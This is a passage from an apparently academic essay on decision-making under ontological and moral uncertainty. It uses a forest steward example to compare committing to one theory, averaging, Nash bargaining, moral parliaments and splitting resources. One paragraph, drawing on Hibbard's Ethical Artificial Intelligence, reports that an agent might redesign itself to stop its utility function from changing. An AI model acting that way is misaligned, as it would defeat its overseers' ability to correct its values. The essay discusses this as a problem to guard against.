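to the score, where V_i(π | o) is the value of the policy after the agent sees o. Since p_i · P_i(o) is proportional to the agent's new credence in ontology i, the instruction that was best for o in the original plan is still best when o arrives, provided that each w_i stays the same. The evidence changes the credences and expected values, but not the rate of exchange between units.

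This also distinguishes two kinds of bet. In the first, advocates for A and B agree to follow A if a survey finds separate roots and B if it finds joined roots. Each is certain of winning, and the deal has the same effect as updating by Bayes' rule. In the second, Tom and Eve agree about the probabilities and differ only in what is at stake for them, so ordinary updating does not replace their deal.

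Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proved a related result for groups. If a rule for choosing among divisions of utility respects unanimous preferences and satisfies linearity, it must be utilitarian, which means it maximizes a sum of people's utilities with fixed weights. Linearity requires the same expected result whether the group decides before or after the uncertainty is resolved. A weaker condition, concavity, allows people to gain by deciding early. Together with unanimity and independence of irrelevant alternatives, concavity permits only utilitarian rules and egalitarian ones, which equalize people's gains on some scale.

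However, fixed weights have to be fixed as of some date. A steward who normalized before the map arrived has k = 1 and cuts in the small wood. A replacement who starts work the next day, with the same evidence and the same instructions, has k = 10 and thins. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would have both stewards use the probabilities they assigned before seeing any evidence. Armstrong also considered using an idealised moment in the past, but thought this was still just picking a time.

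### Reasons to seek or avoid evidence

With fixed scale factors, free evidence never lowers the best expected score, because the agent could always ignore it. The map raises the steward's expected score from 8.4 to 9.1, so it is worth up to 0.7. Without the map, the steward would thin, which is worth 8 under A and 10 under B. With the map, the expected value rises to 9 under A but falls to 9.5 under B, so a botanist who cared only about the organism would have a reason to keep the map from the steward.

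The map is useless to a steward who recomputes, since the result is thinning either way. Before the map arrives, this steward would even pay a contractor to carry out the original plan, knowing that they would not carry it out themselves. In the case of the three offers, a steward who had to answer without learning which offer it was would refuse, which would avoid an expected loss of 1/3 under every candidate.

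Deals about unknown facts give the parties a reason to settle those facts. The argument on the Effective Altruism Forum compares these deals to financial contracts, whose parties pay lawyers and auditors so that nobody can dispute the outcome. Delegates who had traded influence depending on the size of the universe might likewise agree to spend heavily on physics. But the side that seems to have lost would have a reason to keep the question open. One reader told Dai that the universe is almost certainly infinite, in which case the deal would give the delegates who care about scale more influence rather than less.

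If delegates have bargaining power in proportion to credence, those who expect an inquiry into values to reduce their share will oppose it, even if it would make the agent's choices better informed. Russell (2021), in *The Value of Normative Information*, finds that even without bargaining, the principle that learning normative truths is useful, such as what is worth valuing, is inconsistent with the principle that learning empirical truths is useful. An agent that is unsure what to value for its own sake therefore cannot assume that both kinds of inquiry are always worthwhile.

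## Acting on the most probable ontology alone

An agent that acts on a single ontology never has to convert one ontology's units into another's. In the simplest version, the agent picks the candidate ontology i* with the highest credence and follows the policy π with the highest V_i*(π). The other candidates don't affect the choice, however much is at stake in them. The steward, who has a credence of 0.8 in ontology A, therefore cuts the old stems (policy X).

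### Three forms of committing

An agent can commit in different ways:

- Reselecting means choosing the most probable candidate afresh at each decision.
- Settling means choosing one candidate at the start and keeping it for good.
- Anchoring means always judging outcomes by the original ontology, while using whichever ontologies predict best to work out what will happen.

The three approaches lead to different actions once evidence arrives. Suppose one genetic match lowers the credence in A to 0.30. A steward who reselects switches to B and thins lightly. A steward who has settled on A keeps cutting, and would do so even after ten matches, when the odds favour B by about 1.5 billion to one. An anchored steward still counts stems but uses B to predict how many there will be, and so thins if cutting would starve the shared root and kill the young stems too.

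After a history h of actions and observations, Hibbard's agent adopts the program q with the highest P(h | q) · 2^(−length of q), and it chooses again as the history grows. It computes utility within the adopted program alone. Suppose the agent has observed 1, 0, 1. A program that produces 1 with probability 0.8 at each step gives this history a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128, while a program that tosses a fair coin gives it 0.125. If the coin program is one bit shorter, its prior is twice as high, so the agent adopts it and ignores the other.

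### What committing saves

The agent needs no scale factors because it uses only one utility function. For the same reason, an improbable ontology with enormous utilities cannot dominate the decision.

Committing to one candidate ontology also prevents cycles. In the earlier example, weighted voting over options P, Q and R produced a cycle, but an agent that follows only the theory with credence 0.4 ranks R first, Q second and P last. An agent that commits to one ontology also keeps the same model and utility function, so it has no reason to abandon its plan later.

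Using only the most probable ontology also makes the calculation easier. AIXI averages over every program that fits its history, which no computer can do. Hibbard shows that utility is computable if the agent uses a single model with finitely many hidden states. Nobody knows an algorithm that always finds the most probable program, so he suggests an approximate search, for example among programs no longer than the history. The saving matters less when there are few candidate ontologies. A steward with two saves about half the arithmetic.

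Reselecting loses some of this coherence. Suppose the steward is acting on A but expects to reselect after the genetic test. If A is correct, there is a 10% chance of a misleading match, which would lead the steward to thin and get a value of 8 instead of 10. Under A, taking the test therefore lowers the expected value from 10 to 9.8, so the steward should give up as much as 0.2 in value to avoid the test, even if it is free. A steward who averages with k = 1 would welcome the free test, since it raises the best expected score from 8.4 to 9.74.

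*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes the same conflict in agents whose utility function changes as their model of the world improves. An agent might calculate that it can get more of what it currently values by redesigning itself to prevent those changes. Hibbard's earlier work offers a partial safeguard, which is to give the agent a separate training goal that rewards learning about the environment. The agent pursues this goal first and can return to it later if its predictions become less accurate.

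### My Favourite Theory

The moral counterpart of reselecting is to act on the moral theory one considers most probable. Edward Gracely proposed this in 1996, and Ted Lockhart later named it "My Favourite Theory". Gustafsson observes that many people behave this way, calling themselves Kantians or utilitarians and trying to do what their theory requires.

The simple rule doesn't help someone who finds conflicting versions of utilitarianism equally probable, as *Uncertainty and Utilitarianism* points out. Letting people follow either theory when two are tied has odd results. MacAskill and colleagues imagine John, who is evenly split between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life one. He would be allowed to sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday. The rule also lets people needlessly risk acting wrongly when the most probable theory permits two actions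 and the next most probable forbids one of them.

Gustafsson and Olle Torpman repaired both faults in *In Defence of My Favourite Theory* (2014). If several theories tie for first place, the agent may not act on the one it has violated most recently. If the options are equally good under the favourite theory, the agent follows the next most credible theory. Both repairs carry over to ontologies. For example, a steward who finds two policies equally good under A should choose the one that is better under B.

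Gustafsson later gave up the rule because of cases in which an agent expects to learn more. Suppose an agent has equal credence in two theories and is about to receive news that will raise its credence in one of them to 0.6. If the news favours theory 1, the agent will choose between a safe option, worth 4 under both theories, and a risky one, worth 5 under theory 1 and 1 under theory 2. If the news favours theory 2, the risky option will instead be worth 5 under theory 2 and 1 under theory 1. An agent who follows My Favourite Theory will choose the risky option in both cases.

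But if theory 1 is correct, the news has only a 0.6 chance of favouring it, so this plan is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. The plan is worth the same if theory 2 is correct, while always playing safe is worth 4 under either theory. In another of Gustafsson's cases, a coin toss unrelated to the news decides which theory the risky option favours. With the same credences, following the favourite theory is worth 5.3 under each theory and playing safe is worth 6.

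This argument applies at least as well to ontologies. Gustafsson has to defend using 0.6 instead of 0.5 as the chance of favourable news if a moral theory is correct. For an ontology, that number is just the likelihood of an observation, such as a genetic match, which is more probable if the roots are joined.

An agent that settles on one theory's plan at the start avoids the worse plan, but Gustafsson objects that it has to ignore new evidence and treat one moment as special for no good reason. A steward who cuts after ten matches shows how serious it is to ignore new evidence. Gustafsson now thinks that averaging may be the best approach even if the exchange rates are arbitrary, as long as they stay constant. He leaves open the possibility that rationality requires certainty about morality, which would remove the problem for moral theories but not for a steward who has not seen the roots.

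### Stakes and sudden switches

Committing ignores how much is at stake. If thinning were worth 9.99 under A instead of 8, a steward who commits would still cut, giving up everything of value in B to gain a hundredth of a mark in A. Averaging would favour thinning for any k above 0.004, so a steward could defend cutting only by holding that a mark for the organism is worth at most 1/250 of a mark for stems.

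Defenders of My Favourite Theory reply that "more is at stake" assumes a way to convert one theory's values into another's, and that the theories don't include one. This reply has some force for A and B, but none when the rival models measure value in the same unit, as they often do. In Harman's example, a police officer who acted only on her most likely model, in which nobody is behind the targets, would shoot.

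MacAskill and colleagues argue that moral and factual doubt should be treated the same way. Their character Sophie is unsure whether chickens are persons, but cannot tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or what makes something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, it could be extremely important for her to find out which kind she had before choosing dinner, which seems bizarre. A steward who is unsure between B and C, which agree about the roots but count trees differently, is in Sophie's position. If a rule averaged over doubts about the world but acted on the most probable view when the doubt was about values, it could be worthwhile for the steward to work out which kind of doubt they had before felling a tree.

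An agent that commits to the most probable ontology also cannot choose a compromise that is second best under every candidate. In another case from MacAskill and colleagues, Susan can give a medicine to a person, give it to a chimpanzee, or split it between them. She thinks it is as likely as not that the chimpanzee's welfare matters. Splitting the medicine is slightly wrong on either view, but giving all of it to one patient risks a grave wrong. Likewise, a steward who commits to one ontology would never choose selective felling, which is worth 9.8 under A and 9 under B.

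Small changes in credence can have large effects. When A and B are the only candidates, reselecting switches from cutting to thinning as the credence in A falls below 0.5. With k = 1, cutting scores 5 and thinning scores 9 at that credence. Averaging switches where the two policies have equal scores, which is at a credence of 5/6 when k = 1, so choosing one policy over the other near that point makes little difference to the score. A steward who reselects and whose credence hovers around 0.5 might cut half the old stems after one report and start protecting the root after the next.

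### Splitting a candidate into variants

Suppose the steward divides A into three equally likely variants, according to whether the trees grew from local seed, imported seed or planted saplings. Each variant has a credence of about 0.27, which is still higher than B's 0.2. If the steward then divides each variant by two equally likely ages of the stand, each of the six resulting variants has a credence of about 0.13, and B becomes the most probable option. The steward now thins, although the total credence in separate trees is still 0.8 and all six variants recommend cutting.

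MacAskill and colleagues give an extreme example from ethics. Tracy has 98% credence in prioritarianism but is unsure exactly how much extra weight it gives to the worse off, so her credence is spread over 98 versions, each with less than 2%. The theory she finds most probable is then utilitarianism, at 2%. Ontologies are especially prone to this problem because many contain unknown quantities. If the quantity can vary continuously, each exact value may have a probability of zero.

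Gustafsson and Torpman respond by counting two theories as one if the agent is certain it will never face a situation in which they recommend different things. This test is like the earlier one based on the values of policies, except that it compares only recommendations. It would count the six variants of A as one theory if they always agreed. But if they disagreed about a single remote decision, such as what to plant after a fire, they would still count as separate theories, and the steward would act on B today.

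Gustafsson also poses a dilemma for critics who cite cases like Tracy's. If they think an agent should do whatever is most likely to be right, they must deal with that rule's own problems. If they think instead that the versions of prioritarianism belong together, then there is a proper way to group theories, and My Favourite Theory can use it.

The second option works for the variants of A, which share a utility function and an account of the roots, but other cases are less clear. Suppose the credences are 0.4 in A, 0.35 in B and 0.25 in D, in which the wood consists of several organisms with many stems each. The most probable group is B and D, with 0.6, if the steward groups them because both have shared roots, but it is A and D, with 0.65, if the steward groups those because both contain more than one organism.

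Gustafsson adds that a bias against theories with an arbitrary element may be justified, since arbitrariness is a fault. However, the steward's credence of 0.8 should already account for any such fault in A, so comparing the variants one by one would penalise A for it twice.

Another reply is to group candidates by what they recommend. Under "My Favourite Option", the agent chooses the action most likely to be right, so the steward cuts, which has a 0.8 probability of being right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this rule depends on how one counts options. If each of the six variants recommends cutting a slightly different set of stems, no single way of cutting has a probability above 0.13, and the rule selects thinning, at 0.2. The problem is worse when the options are complete policies, because two ontologies that agree about today's action will rarely agree about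 every later one. The rule also ignores stakes and can produce the cycle among P, Q and R.

Christian Tarsney's version groups theories that share a unit, averages within each group, and follows the group with the most credence. This suits ontologies better than many moral theories, since all the variants of A measure utility in healthy stems. MacAskill and colleagues object that it does not help Tracy if her versions of prioritarianism share no unit. It still ignores the stakes in every group except the one it follows, and Gustafsson notes that his argument about learning applies to it too.

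### Selecting a model in statistics

Statisticians face a similar choice between selecting one model and averaging several. If they select one, they may pick the most probable model, or the one that fits best after a penalty for each parameter. A single model is easier to explain and calculate with, but its predictions don't account for uncertainty about whether it is the right model.

After one genetic match, averaging over A and B gives a 0.70 chance that the next pair will match, while selecting B gives 0.95. If the averaged probability is correct, selecting B adds about 0.47 bits to the expected log loss on the next prediction. After a second match, the extra loss falls to about 0.02 bits because B's credence has risen to 0.96. Selection also adds little loss when the leading models make nearly the same predictions.

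For decisions, we can limit the loss in a similar way. The policy chosen by averaging cannot be better under i* than the one that i* itself recommends. The loss in score from committing is therefore at most

Σ p_j · w_j · D_j, summing over all candidates j except i*,

where D_j is the gap between the best and worst policies under ontology j. For the steward with k = 1, the limit is 0.2 × 10 = 2, and the actual loss is 8.4 − 8 = 0.4. Committing therefore loses little if the rivals have little credence relative to what is at stake in them, or if the leading ontology's best policy is also nearly the best under the others.

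High credence in an ontology is not enough to justify acting on it alone. If the steward's credence in A were 0.999, the limit would be 0.01 with k = 1 but 10 with k = 1,000. More evidence does not always help either, because no observation can change the odds between B and C.

### Anchoring values to the original ontology

Anchoring avoids some of these problems because the agent commits to one ontology only for its values. It can still average over every ontology's predictions if it translates the predicted states into the original ontology, for example by de Blanc's method. Every scale factor is then 1. An anchored agent would respond to stakes, and splitting a candidate ontology into variants would not change its choices as long as the variants together had the same credence, predictions and translations as the undivided candidate.

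People already do something similar, according to *Ontological Crisis in Humans*. They keep an everyday model in which people and objects are basic, and use physics only to make better predictions. They can therefore use modern physics without deciding which movements of particles amount to pain. Wei Dai calls this clever but doubts that it would work in a future where people have huge numbers of copies or merge into group minds with no clear boundaries. It would be unclear how to count people in such a future using the everyday model.

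Anchoring works best when the old things still exist but turn out to be made of something else. One reader of the essay remarked that learning that apples are made of atoms had not made them harder to eat. Another thought it much harder to cope with learning that something in one's ontology does not exist. An agent that valued only that thing would have nothing left to pursue.

An anchored agent also cannot value distinctions that its original ontology lacks. In de Blanc's best run, translating from the five-position corridor to the four-position one and back almost always recovered the end positions, but recovered the middle position only 28% of the time. A goal of standing exactly in the middle would be hard to express in the old four-position model, which has no middle position.

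Such gaps matter if the original utility function only approximated what somebody wanted. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* recommends updating the utility function along with the model because errors in the model cause errors in what the agent values. A landowner who believed that every stem was a separate tree might have asked for as many stems as possible. After seeing the joined roots, the landowner might ask the steward to protect the organism, but a steward anchored to A would still count stems.

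## Hedging by averaging, bargaining or dividing resources

A steward who is unsure whether ontology A or B is correct can hedge by averaging the two ontologies' values, looking for a policy that advocates of both would accept, or dividing resources between the two ontologies. Committing to A gives up everything of value in B to gain a little in A.

### Maximizing expected choiceworthiness

Averaging over moral theories is called "maximizing expected choiceworthiness". The choiceworthiness of an option under a theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is correct. For each option, the agent multiplies the choiceworthiness under each theory by the agent's credence in that theory and adds up the results. The agent then picks the option with the highest total.

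*Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins, 2025) describes a lottery winner who can give the prize to a malaria charity or to relatives. An impartial theory, with credence 0.4, assigns these options values of 1,000 and 10. A theory about family duties, with credence 0.6, assigns them values of 40 and 60. Weighted by credence, the charity's value is 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 40 = 424 and the relatives' is 40, so the winner should choose the charity even though the family-duties theory is more probable.

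MacAskill and colleagues defend this rule by analogy with ordinary uncertainty. People do not use one decision rule for doubts about biology and another for doubts about politics, so a special rule for moral doubt would need a justification. MacAskill and colleagues also argue that it makes sense to assign chances to moral truths, even though these truths, unlike the weather, could not have been otherwise. Their example is a bet that pays $1 if the 1,000th digit of π is a 7. That digit could not have been otherwise either, yet someone who hasn't worked it out should pay up to 10 cents for the bet.

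Kaczmarek and colleagues see two problems with comparing moral uncertainty to gambling. The first is that gamblers can measure every outcome in dollars, while moral theories may share no common scale. The second is that, in their view, someone torn between moral theories should look for a good compromise rather than a good gamble.

Uncertainty about ontologies fits the analogy better in one respect. Whether the aspens' roots are joined is a factual question, so the steward needs no special argument for treating it as one. But the steward still has no common unit like the casino's dollars, so the argument supports averaging but doesn't determine the scale factors.

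### An improbable ontology with enormous stakes

Suppose the steward hears of ontology E, in which neglecting the wood is worth 100,000 and cutting and thinning are each worth 0. The steward gives E a credence of 0.001, which lowers the credences in A and B to 0.7992 and 0.1998. If every scale factor is 1, cutting scores 7.99, thinning scores 8.39 and neglect scores 100.

Neglect wins easily, although it is the worst policy under A and no better than cutting under B. It would still win if the credence in E were 0.0001. Philosophers call this effect "swamping" or "fanaticism".

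Swamping can happen without any doubt about morality. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) describes Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects feel nothing. She reads that about 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, more than a billion for every person, and devotes nearly all her time and money to relieving their suffering. She is unsure which creatures are sentient, and an agent could be unsure in the same way about the contents of an ontology.

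The effect is also hard to remove without losing sensitivity to stakes, which is valuable. Makins compares this sensitivity to wearing a seat belt, which makes sense even though a crash is unlikely. A separate problem is that a policy's expected value is undefined if the policy is infinitely good under one candidate and infinitely bad under another.

The right remedy depends on where the figure of 100,000 comes from. The steward may be counting healthy stems under both A and E, with far more stems depending on the choice if E is correct. Or the figure may only reflect the scale on which somebody recorded E's utilities.

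### Capping, rescaling and ignoring

One remedy is to cap utility. If no outcome can be worth more than 1,000 on the common scale, E adds at most 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 to the score of neglect, and the steward thins. With a cap of 10,000, E would add 10 and neglect would win again. The cap has to apply after the steward has chosen the scale factors, because a larger w_E can offset a cap in E's own units. A cap therefore cannot replace a common scale.

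A limit also makes an agent too cautious about large gains. A steward whose utility stops rising at 1,000 healthy stems would choose 1,000 for certain over a 99.9% chance of 100,000. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) cites a result by the philosopher Nick Beckstead that every approach to uncertainty either lets tiny chances of huge payoffs dominate, is too timid about large gains, or can produce circular preferences.

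Normalizing by range shrinks E's 100,000 to the same range as the other candidates'. If that range is 10, E adds only 0.01 to the score of neglect. This is reasonable if the large number came from an arbitrary scale, but if 100,000 stems really are at stake, normalizing discards the most important fact.

The steward could instead ignore every candidate with a credence below some threshold, such as 0.01. This removes E whatever its scale, but the result depends on how the steward divides up the candidates. If the steward split B into 25 variants with a credence of 0.008 each, all of them would fall below the threshold and the steward would cut. The steward would also ignore five hundred different candidates with a credence of 0.001 each, even though together they would hold half the total credence.

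A common objection to ignoring small risks is that they accumulate. Someone who takes a 0.1% risk on 1,000 independent occasions has a 63% chance of at least one disaster. This objection is weaker against ignoring a single ontology E, because E is correct either on every occasion or on none.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that some philosophers would permit a credence of exactly zero in sufficiently outlandish possibilities. This is riskier for an agent that learns, because updating by Bayes' rule cannot raise a credence of zero, whatever the evidence.

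### Using the agent's own desires

Makins argues that swamping has the same source as two other problems. One is that averaging excludes theories that don't come with numbers, such as the Ten Commandments. The other is that the numbers of different theories may share no scale. All three arise, according to Makins, because the agent takes its values directly from the theories. It should ask instead how much it would want each option, supposing that a given theory were true. The quantity to maximize becomes

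Σ P(T_j) · d(A | T_j), summing over all theories j,

where d(A | T_j) is the strength of the agent's desire for option A on that supposition.

Someone wondering whether to tell a friend the painful truth about their singing can imagine that lying is forbidden and consider how much they would then want to be honest. The prohibition itself doesn't need a numerical value. All the desires belong to one person, so they are already on one scale. Swamping also becomes less common, because the rule doesn't require a person's desires to be as extreme as the theory's values. If someone's desires are that extreme, Makins sees no reason why they shouldn't dominate.

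The proposal depends on comparing how strongly someone desires things under different suppositions. The philosopher Richard Bradley considers such comparisons confused, since a supposition is a standpoint from which one judges, not part of what one judges. Makins replies that people make them all the time, for example when they want to go to the beach much more if it is sunny than if it rains.

The relevant desires here are the landowner's, so the steward could ask how much the landowner would want light thinning if the wood were one organism, compared with how much they would want cutting if it were forty trees. A clear answer would determine k. But an agent may have only its separate utility functions to consult. In that case d(A | T_j) is just U_j, so the scale is still missing and the swamping remains.

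### Bargaining from a fallback

Bargaining theory studies parties who can all gain by cooperating but disagree about how to do so. If they cannot agree, they get a fallback, which economists call the disagreement point. John Nash proposed in 1950 that they should maximize the product of their gains over the fallback. Kaczmarek and colleagues list four conditions that only this rule satisfies:

- Changing the units of one party's utility makes no difference.
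- No available alternative is better for one party and worse for none.
- Parties in identical positions do equally well.
- Removing an option that the parties would not have chosen changes nothing.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply the rule to moral theories, using the credence in each theory as an exponent. For ontologies, the agent would choose the policy with the highest value of

N(π) = Π (V_i(π) − d_i)^(p_i), multiplying over all candidate ontologies i,

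where d_i is the value of the fallback under ontology i. The agent considers only policies that are at least as good as the fallback under every candidate. Multiplying the utilities of ontology i by a multiplies every policy's product by the same number, a^(p_i), so the agent needs no scale factors. Splitting a candidate into identical copies has no effect either, because the exponents of the copies add up to the original one.

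Suppose the steward's fallback is neglect, which is worth 0 under both A and B. The products are then:

- cutting: 10^0.8 × 0^0.2 = 0;
- light thinning: 8^0.8 × 10^0.2 ≈ 8.4;
- neglect: 0.

The steward should thin. Thinning is still the solution if the steward may also choose by lottery, but only by a narrow margin. If the credence in A were 0.9, the best plan would be to toss a fair coin to decide between cutting and thinning.

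Other fallbacks lead to different results:

| Fallback | Value in A | Value in B | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect | 0 | 0 | Thin |
| For each ontology, the worse of cutting and thinning | 8 | 0 | Cut with probability 0.8, otherwise thin |
| Pick an ontology at random by credence and follow its best policy | 9.6 | 2 | Cut with probability 0.8, otherwise thin |
| A standing order to cut | 10 | 0 | Cut |

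The steward no longer has to find k but must now find a fallback. When people bargain, the fallback is whatever would happen if talks failed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that theories do not literally bargain, so there may be no fact about what their fallback is. They suggest choosing one that gives sensible results.

Ontology E shows how much can depend on the choice of fallback. If the fallback is neglect, cutting and thinning are both worse than neglect under E, so no alternative is acceptable under all three ontologies. The steward therefore neglects the wood because of an ontology with a credence of only 0.001. But if the fallback is the worst value that each ontology gives to any of the three policies, the solution is to thin with probability 0.999 and neglect the wood with probability 0.001.

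An improbable theory can also win when the fallback is not the policy it ranks highest. Suppose one option is worth 10 under a theory with credence 0.99 and 0 under a theory with credence 0.01, while a second option is worth 0 and 10 respectively. If the fallback is worth −2,000 under the probable theory and −1 under the improbable one, the bargaining solution is the second option. The probable theory has a weak bargaining position because the fallback is so bad under it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that bargaining is less prone to swamping than averaging is, but not immune to it.

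### Risk between ontologies and risk within one

Maximizing Nash's product is equivalent to maximizing Σ p_i · log(V_i(π) − d_i). The logarithm makes the agent averse to risk between candidates, but not to risk within one, because V_i is an ordinary expected value. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think this combination is a mistake. In one of their examples, James is unsure whether poverty or animal welfare matters more and wants to split his budget between them. With suitable fallbacks, the formula supports a split, but a weighted coin toss for the whole budget scores just as high. Few people who want to split a budget would be as happy with the toss.

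A further difficulty with ontologies is that the same doubt can sometimes be described either as doubt about the ontology or as doubt about the state of the world, and the choice can change the result of bargaining. Suppose a disease has a 50% chance of striking the wood. Policy G is worth 16 if the disease does not strike and 0 if it does, policy H is worth 7 either way, and the fallback is worth 0. If the steward treats the disease as an uncertain event within one ontology, G is worth 8 and beats H. If the steward lists two ontologies, one with the disease and one without, G's product is 0 and H's is 7, so H wins. (With lotteries allowed, the bargaining solution is H with probability 8/9.) Averaging favours G under both descriptions, provided the two ontologies have the same scale factor.

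In their 2019 paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one form of averaging. Their conclusion in the version published in 2024, which Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, is that bargaining is neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

### A parliament of ontologies

Nick Bostrom suggested the moral parliament in 2006 and developed the idea with Toby Ord. Each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to the decision-maker's credence in it. In Newberry and Ord's description, the delegates first negotiate, and can trade votes on one motion for votes on another or propose new options. They then vote, believing that the winner will be chosen by proportional-chances voting, in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. In fact, the option with the most votes wins.

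The imagined lottery gives even a large majority a reason to negotiate, because any vote for an option it dislikes might decide the outcome. In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives credence 0.4 to a theory that counts only human welfare, 0.3 to one that also counts pigs, 0.1 to one that counts all animals, and 0.2 to an absolute ban on pork. If she followed her most probable theory, she would order the pie. The linguine is the option most likely to be permissible, at 0.5. Newberry and Ord expect her parliament to settle on the curry, since no delegate strongly objects to it.

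The steward's parliament would have 80 delegates for A and 20 for B. Without a deal, the delegates expect the steward to cut with probability 0.8 and thin with probability 0.2, which is worth 9.6 under A and 2 under B. Selective felling is worth 9.8 under A and 9 under B, so it would be better for both sides and all the delegates would vote for it.

If cutting and thinning are the only options, the delegates have nothing to trade and the steward cuts. A participant in the online discussion *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* objected that, with only one decision to make, the parliament would choose an option that is slightly better on a slightly more probable theory, even if it is vastly worse on the other. Another participant suggested that delegates should negotiate before they know which decisions will arise.

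Newberry and Ord argue that averaging rarely selects a compromise. For example, suppose two options are worth (10, 0) and (0, 10) under two theories, and a third is worth (4, 4). No positive scale factors make the third option best on average, but a parliament might choose it. However, a fair coin toss between the first two options is worth 5 under both theories. If the numbers are expected utilities, the toss is better than the compromise whichever theory is correct, so preferring the compromise requires a separate reason to avoid such lotteries.

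### A trade between two decisions

Suppose the steward also has money for either a deer fence or a drainage ditch. Deer eat young stems, so the fence is worth 12 under A and nothing under B. The ditch is worth 1 under B and nothing under A. These values add to those of cutting or thinning.

| Plan | Value in A | Value in B |
|---|---|---|
| No deal, with a separate lottery for each decision | 19.2 | 2.2 |
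| Cut and build the fence | 22 | 0 |
| Thin and build the fence | 20 | 10 |
| Cut and dig the ditch | 10 | 1 |
| Thin and dig the ditch | 8 | 11 |

Delegates for A can agree to thin in return for votes for the fence. This deal is better than no deal under both ontologies, but the comparison assumes that the delegates believe in the lotteries. In a real majority vote, A's delegates would win both decisions and get 22. Newberry and Ord say we may stipulate that imaginary delegates do not know this, and that stipulation gives the minority its bargaining power here.

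The trade is possible only if the steward considers the decisions together. If the parliament takes them separately, it votes to cut and then to build the fence. With averaging, the grouping makes no difference, and thinning is better than cutting whenever k is above 0.8. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call bargaining's dependence on how decisions are grouped the "problem of small worlds". In their example, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person to save two, and whether to donate to help homeless people or to reduce the risk of human extinction. Under Nash's rule, she should toss a coin for each decision if she treats them separately. If she treats them together, she should let the two die and donate to reduce the risk of extinction, which is nearly the best plan under both of her theories.

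Treating all the decisions in a lifetime as a single decision solves the problem in principle, but the calculation is too large to be useful. Kaczmarek and colleagues propose combining as many decisions as the agent can make at once. The steward can decide about the stems and the fence together. A program that compares complete policies could combine far more, so under this rule an agent's choices would depend partly on its computing power.

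### Bets between delegates who disagree about the facts

Delegates for two moral theories may agree about all the consequences of a plan and disagree only about their importance, but delegates for two ontologies also disagree about what will happen. The roots are separate under A, so A's delegates, who judge plans by V_A, see no danger of starving a shared root. B's delegates are therefore bargaining to prevent something that A's delegates think is impossible.

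This makes better deals possible. Suppose a reliable survey can show, before the steward acts, whether the roots are joined. The delegates could agree to build the fence in any case, and to cut if the roots are separate or thin if they are joined. This plan is worth 22 under A, where the survey would find separate roots, and 10 under B, where it would find joined ones. Compared with thinning and building the fence whatever the survey shows, A's side gains 2 and B's side loses nothing.

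The delegates have to write such a contract in terms of actions and observations, which both ontologies share. "Thin if the survey reports joined roots" is a workable term, but "protect the organism" is not, because A contains no such organism. B and C predict the same observations, so their delegates cannot bet against each other about the roots. They can still trade when some decisions have higher stakes under B and others have higher stakes under C.

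When evidence is imperfect, the parliament risks counting the same observation twice. After one genetic match, Bayes' rule lowers A's share of the delegates from 80% to 30%. If A's delegates had also bet some of their seats on the test, they would lose those too. The parliament can avoid this by reassigning seats according to the new credences and allowing only bets that both sides still want when they know seats will be reassigned this way.

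Participants in the online discussion also considered agreements that would insure delegates against losing influence when credences change. Delegates for ontologies have little reason to want this. The test raises A's expected share from 80% to 92% if A is correct, and B's from 20% to 67% if B is correct. Each side therefore expects to gain from the test and has no reason to block it.

### Dividing resources

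An agent can sometimes avoid a joint decision by giving each candidate ontology its own budget. Under a rule that Kaczmarek and colleagues call "Proportionality", an agent with a credence of 0.6 in a theory spends 60% of its resources as that theory recommends. They note that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy divides money among "worldviews" in roughly this way. These worldviews combine moral and factual assumptions, so they resemble candidate ontologies more closely than pure moral theories do.

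Averaging seldom supports such a split. In one of their examples, Jane has credence 0.6 in a theory on which a dollar for deworming does five times as much good as a dollar for soup kitchens, and 0.4 in a theory on which the reverse is true. If the theories share a unit of value, a dollar for deworming is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on average, and a dollar for soup kitchens is worth 2.6. Unless the benefits diminish as she spends more, she should give everything to deworming.

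When an agent has one utility function and is uncertain only about facts, dividing resources in proportion to credence is usually wasteful. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, someone who always guesses heads will be right 60% of the time, while someone who guesses heads on only 60% of the tosses will be right 52% of the time. An agent should therefore not divide its resources among ontologies that differ only in their facts and share a unit of value. It can average over those first, and then consider dividing resources only between groups that have no common unit.

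Separate budgets can also work against each other. Suppose Jane is evenly torn between a theory that favours creating more happy people and one that says it is wrong to create anyone. Half her money goes to fertility treatment and half to contraception, and the effects cancel out. Both theories rank spending it all on mosquito nets above this split. Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore treat the proportional split as the fallback for bargaining between the theories, and apply Nash's rule to find the solution. They use equal exponents because the credences have already determined each theory's share of the money. In this case the solution is to spend everything on nets.

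Some actions cannot be divided. A person can either push someone in front of a runaway trolley to save two others or not push. No mixture of the two would partly satisfy both a theory that requires pushing and one that forbids it. The nearest equivalent is a lottery in which each theory's chance of winning equals the agent's credence in it. If the agent has a credence of 0.1 in the theory that requires pushing, there is a 10% chance that the agent kills the person. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. The alternative they offer is to let the theories bargain as if there would be a lottery, after which the agent takes the action most likely to win, which here means not pushing.

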